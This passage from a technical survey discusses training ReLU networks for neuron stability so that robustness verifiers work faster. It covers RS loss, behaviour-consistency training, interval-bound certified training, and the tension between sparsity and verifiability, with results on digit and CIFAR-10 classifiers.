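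| Network | Largest gain in stable neurons without loss of accuracy | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 256, digits | over 26 percentage points | RS loss with NIP |
| Six layers of 256, digits | 55 points | RS loss with SIP |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | about 1 point | stable pruning |

The gain was small for the convolutional network because nearly all its neurons were already stable. On the two-layer network, bias shaping raised the share of stable neurons by another 7 percentage points and lowered accuracy by just over one point.

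SDD, NIP and SIP did best overall, even though other methods gave tighter bounds. Which of the three came first depended on the verifier and the problem. Training with RS loss and ALRo took more than five times as long as the baseline on the two-layer network, and RS loss was impractical with either linear relaxation on the convolutional network. SDD adds almost no computation, because it uses values that training already produces. Rough values of l and u may be enough, because training only needs to move the neurons in the right direction.

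Verification improved along with stability. In the best case, a verifier solved 5.92 times as many problems with no loss of accuracy. MN-BaB already solved all 50 problems on each digit network, but RS loss with NIP made it 14 times faster on the two-layer network, and more than 30 times faster when about one point of accuracy was given up. The values of ε for digits were only 0.012 to 0.020. These are the best results among many combinations, so a combination chosen in advance will probably do worse.

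### Consistency between an image and its neighbour

Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025), train for stability without computing any bounds. They want each neuron to have the same phase at a training image x and at every other image x′ within ε of it. For each x, they use several gradient steps to search for the x′ where the neurons behave least consistently with x, and then train the network to behave more consistently between x and x′.

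Whether two phases match is binary and gives no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues use the cosine similarity between a layer's pre-activations at x and at x′. This is only loosely related to the phases. If two neurons have pre-activations (3, 0.1) at x and (3, −0.1) at x′, the cosine is 0.998 even though one neuron has switched. If the pre-activations are (1, 1) and (3, 0.1), the cosine is only 0.73 even though neither has switched. Shrinking a whole layer can improve RS loss but not the cosine.

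Liu and colleagues give more weight to layers with fewer neurons, because they expect constraining the wide middle layers too much would limit what the network can express. They compared their method with RS loss and two standard adversarial training methods, Madry and TRADES. All the networks in the next table have about 1.9 million parameters and were trained on digits with ε = 0.3. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with a 120-second limit.

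| Training | Test accuracy | Stable at ε = 0.1 | Stable at ε = 0.2 | Proved at ε = 0.2 | Mean time at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 99.3% | 69.3% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 113 s |
| TRADES | 99.1% | 78.4% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 112 s |
| RS loss | 99.3% | 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 113 s |
| Behaviour consistency | 99.0% | 92.1% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 68 s |

At ε = 0.3, the network trained for consistency still had 52.5% stable neurons, while the other three had almost none. The verifier proved no claims for any of the four networks. In a smaller network with 0.16 million parameters and a similar share of stable neurons (47.8%), it proved 60.1% of the claims. Percentages of stable neurons are therefore hard to compare across networks of different sizes, because the verifier's search depends on the number of neurons that remain undecided.

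RS loss performed much worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments than in the original work by Xiao and colleagues. One of Liu and colleagues' networks, with 0.17 million parameters, appears to have the same design as the original digit classifier. At ε = 0.3, the version trained with RS loss had 1.4% stable neurons, and the verifier proved 3.9% of the claims. In the original, about 102 of the 4,804 ReLUs were undecided, so 98% were stable, and the verifier proved 80.68% of the images robust. The original results were probably better because those experiments also used a weight penalty, pruning and a tuned weight on the RS loss. The table therefore doesn't show that training for consistency beats the full method of Xiao and colleagues.

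The two methods also work together. When Liu and colleagues combined RS loss with consistency training on the largest digit network, 78.9% of neurons were stable at ε = 0.2, the verifier proved 88.5% of the claims, and accuracy was 98.8%. Combining consistency training with Madry's method on the two smaller networks lowered accuracy by 3.9 and 5.7 points, and the verifier proved fewer claims at ε = 0.1 than before. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tuned the methods to similar accuracies at ε = 2/255. Consistency training again led to the most proofs, with up to 80.1% stable neurons in the largest network.

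### Why interval training turns neurons off

Certified training includes the network's computed bounds in the training objective. The usual version, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a box of inputs through the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the aim as finding a guaranteed lower limit on how far the correct label's score exceeds every other score. Training then increases that limit. After the first weight matrix W, the box is centred on W·x and extends ε·|W| in each direction, the same r as in the margin rule.

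This objective has no term for stability, but it still affects the phases, because wide bounds in one layer widen the next layer's bounds. For a neuron with pre-activation bounds 1 apart, the output range has width 1 if the bounds are 1 and 2, 0.5 if they are −0.5 and 0.5, and 0 if they are −2 and −1. Turning neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the final bounds. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports this bias towards inactive neurons and warns that too many of them reduce the network's capacity and block gradients.

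The networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified fit this pattern. The network with certified training, which used linear bounds instead of intervals, had far more stably inactive neurons than the adversarially trained one. Certified training can thus increase sparsity and stability in the same run, even though its objective has no term for either.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, measures the share of neurons that an unmodified input activates, which is 1 minus the activation sparsity. For digits at ε = 0.1, two newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, turned off more neurons than IBP and still had better ordinary and certified accuracy, although researchers had assumed that a low share of active neurons was harmful. At large ε, the certified methods could not keep more neurons active. Neurons that die during training are also hard to reactivate.

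Undecided neurons make certified training harder because they loosen the bounds that it minimises. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) links the number of undecided neurons to the gap in robust error between certified and adversarial training. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* gives each possible output in the computed set its own gradient, so that training can shrink the whole set.

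Training on the output bounds can work better than targeting stability. Xiao and colleagues list a certified training method from 2018 that reached 54.2% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with proofs for 35.2% of the images. Their own network with RS loss reached 40.45% and 20.27%. (The certified network faced a slightly smaller ε, 7.65/255 instead of 8/255, and its result covers 500 images.)

### Whether one training run can serve both aims

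An engineer may want a network that is both fast to run and easy to verify. These aims conflict if the input region contains every input the network will ever receive. A stably inactive neuron serves both aims, but the engineer can delete it. A stably active neuron helps only with verification. After the engineer deletes the stably inactive neurons, all remaining zeros come from unstable neurons, whose phases the verifier may have to determine.

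The two aims are more compatible when each claim covers only a small region around one input. A neuron can then be stably inactive around most inputs and stably active around the rest. Neuron A has a weight of 1, so on regions of radius 0.05 it is unstable only if the centre lies between 0.85 and 0.95. If no data fall in that band, A is stable in every region the verifier checks. It is still off for most inputs, but the engineer can't delete it because it is on for some.

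Training for both aims means keeping pre-activations at least r away from zero, with most of them negative. RS loss helps keep them away from zero, and an L1 penalty on the activations helps make them negative. For a neuron like A, both penalties lower the bias. For a neuron like B, RS loss raises the bias and the L1 penalty lowers it, so the outcome depends on their relative weights. In the earlier example of ReLU(x + b) on [0, 1], suppose RS loss has a weight of 1 and the gradient from the task itself is ignored. With an L1 weight of λ = 0.2, B's bias falls from 1 to about 0.55 and stays there, so B remains stably active. With λ = 0.5, the bias keeps falling until B passes through the unstable range and becomes stably inactive.

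Another option is to replace max(0, z) in the activation penalty with max(0, u), where u is the upper bound on z over the region. The penalty then stays positive until the neuron is off throughout the region, which adds the missing margin. In a relufied model with gates, this may help the verifier more than RS loss does, because a stably inactive gate removes a product as well as a ReLU. For a region around the input vector of a single feed-forward network, u is z + r, which takes little extra computation. But none of the works named here trains with this penalty, or with RS loss and an activation penalty together, so it is unknown how much accuracy would be lost.

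Stability also limits the functions a network can compute. If every neuron is stable on a region, the network is linear there. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x| exactly on [−1, 1], but both neurons are unstable. With only stable neurons, the output would be a straight line, and every straight line differs from |x| by at least 0.5 somewhere on the interval. Small regions around individual images may contain few bends like the one in |x| at 0, which would explain why the digit classifiers lost so little accuracy. As ε grows, more regions contain a bend that is necessary for the task, and training for stability has to remove it.
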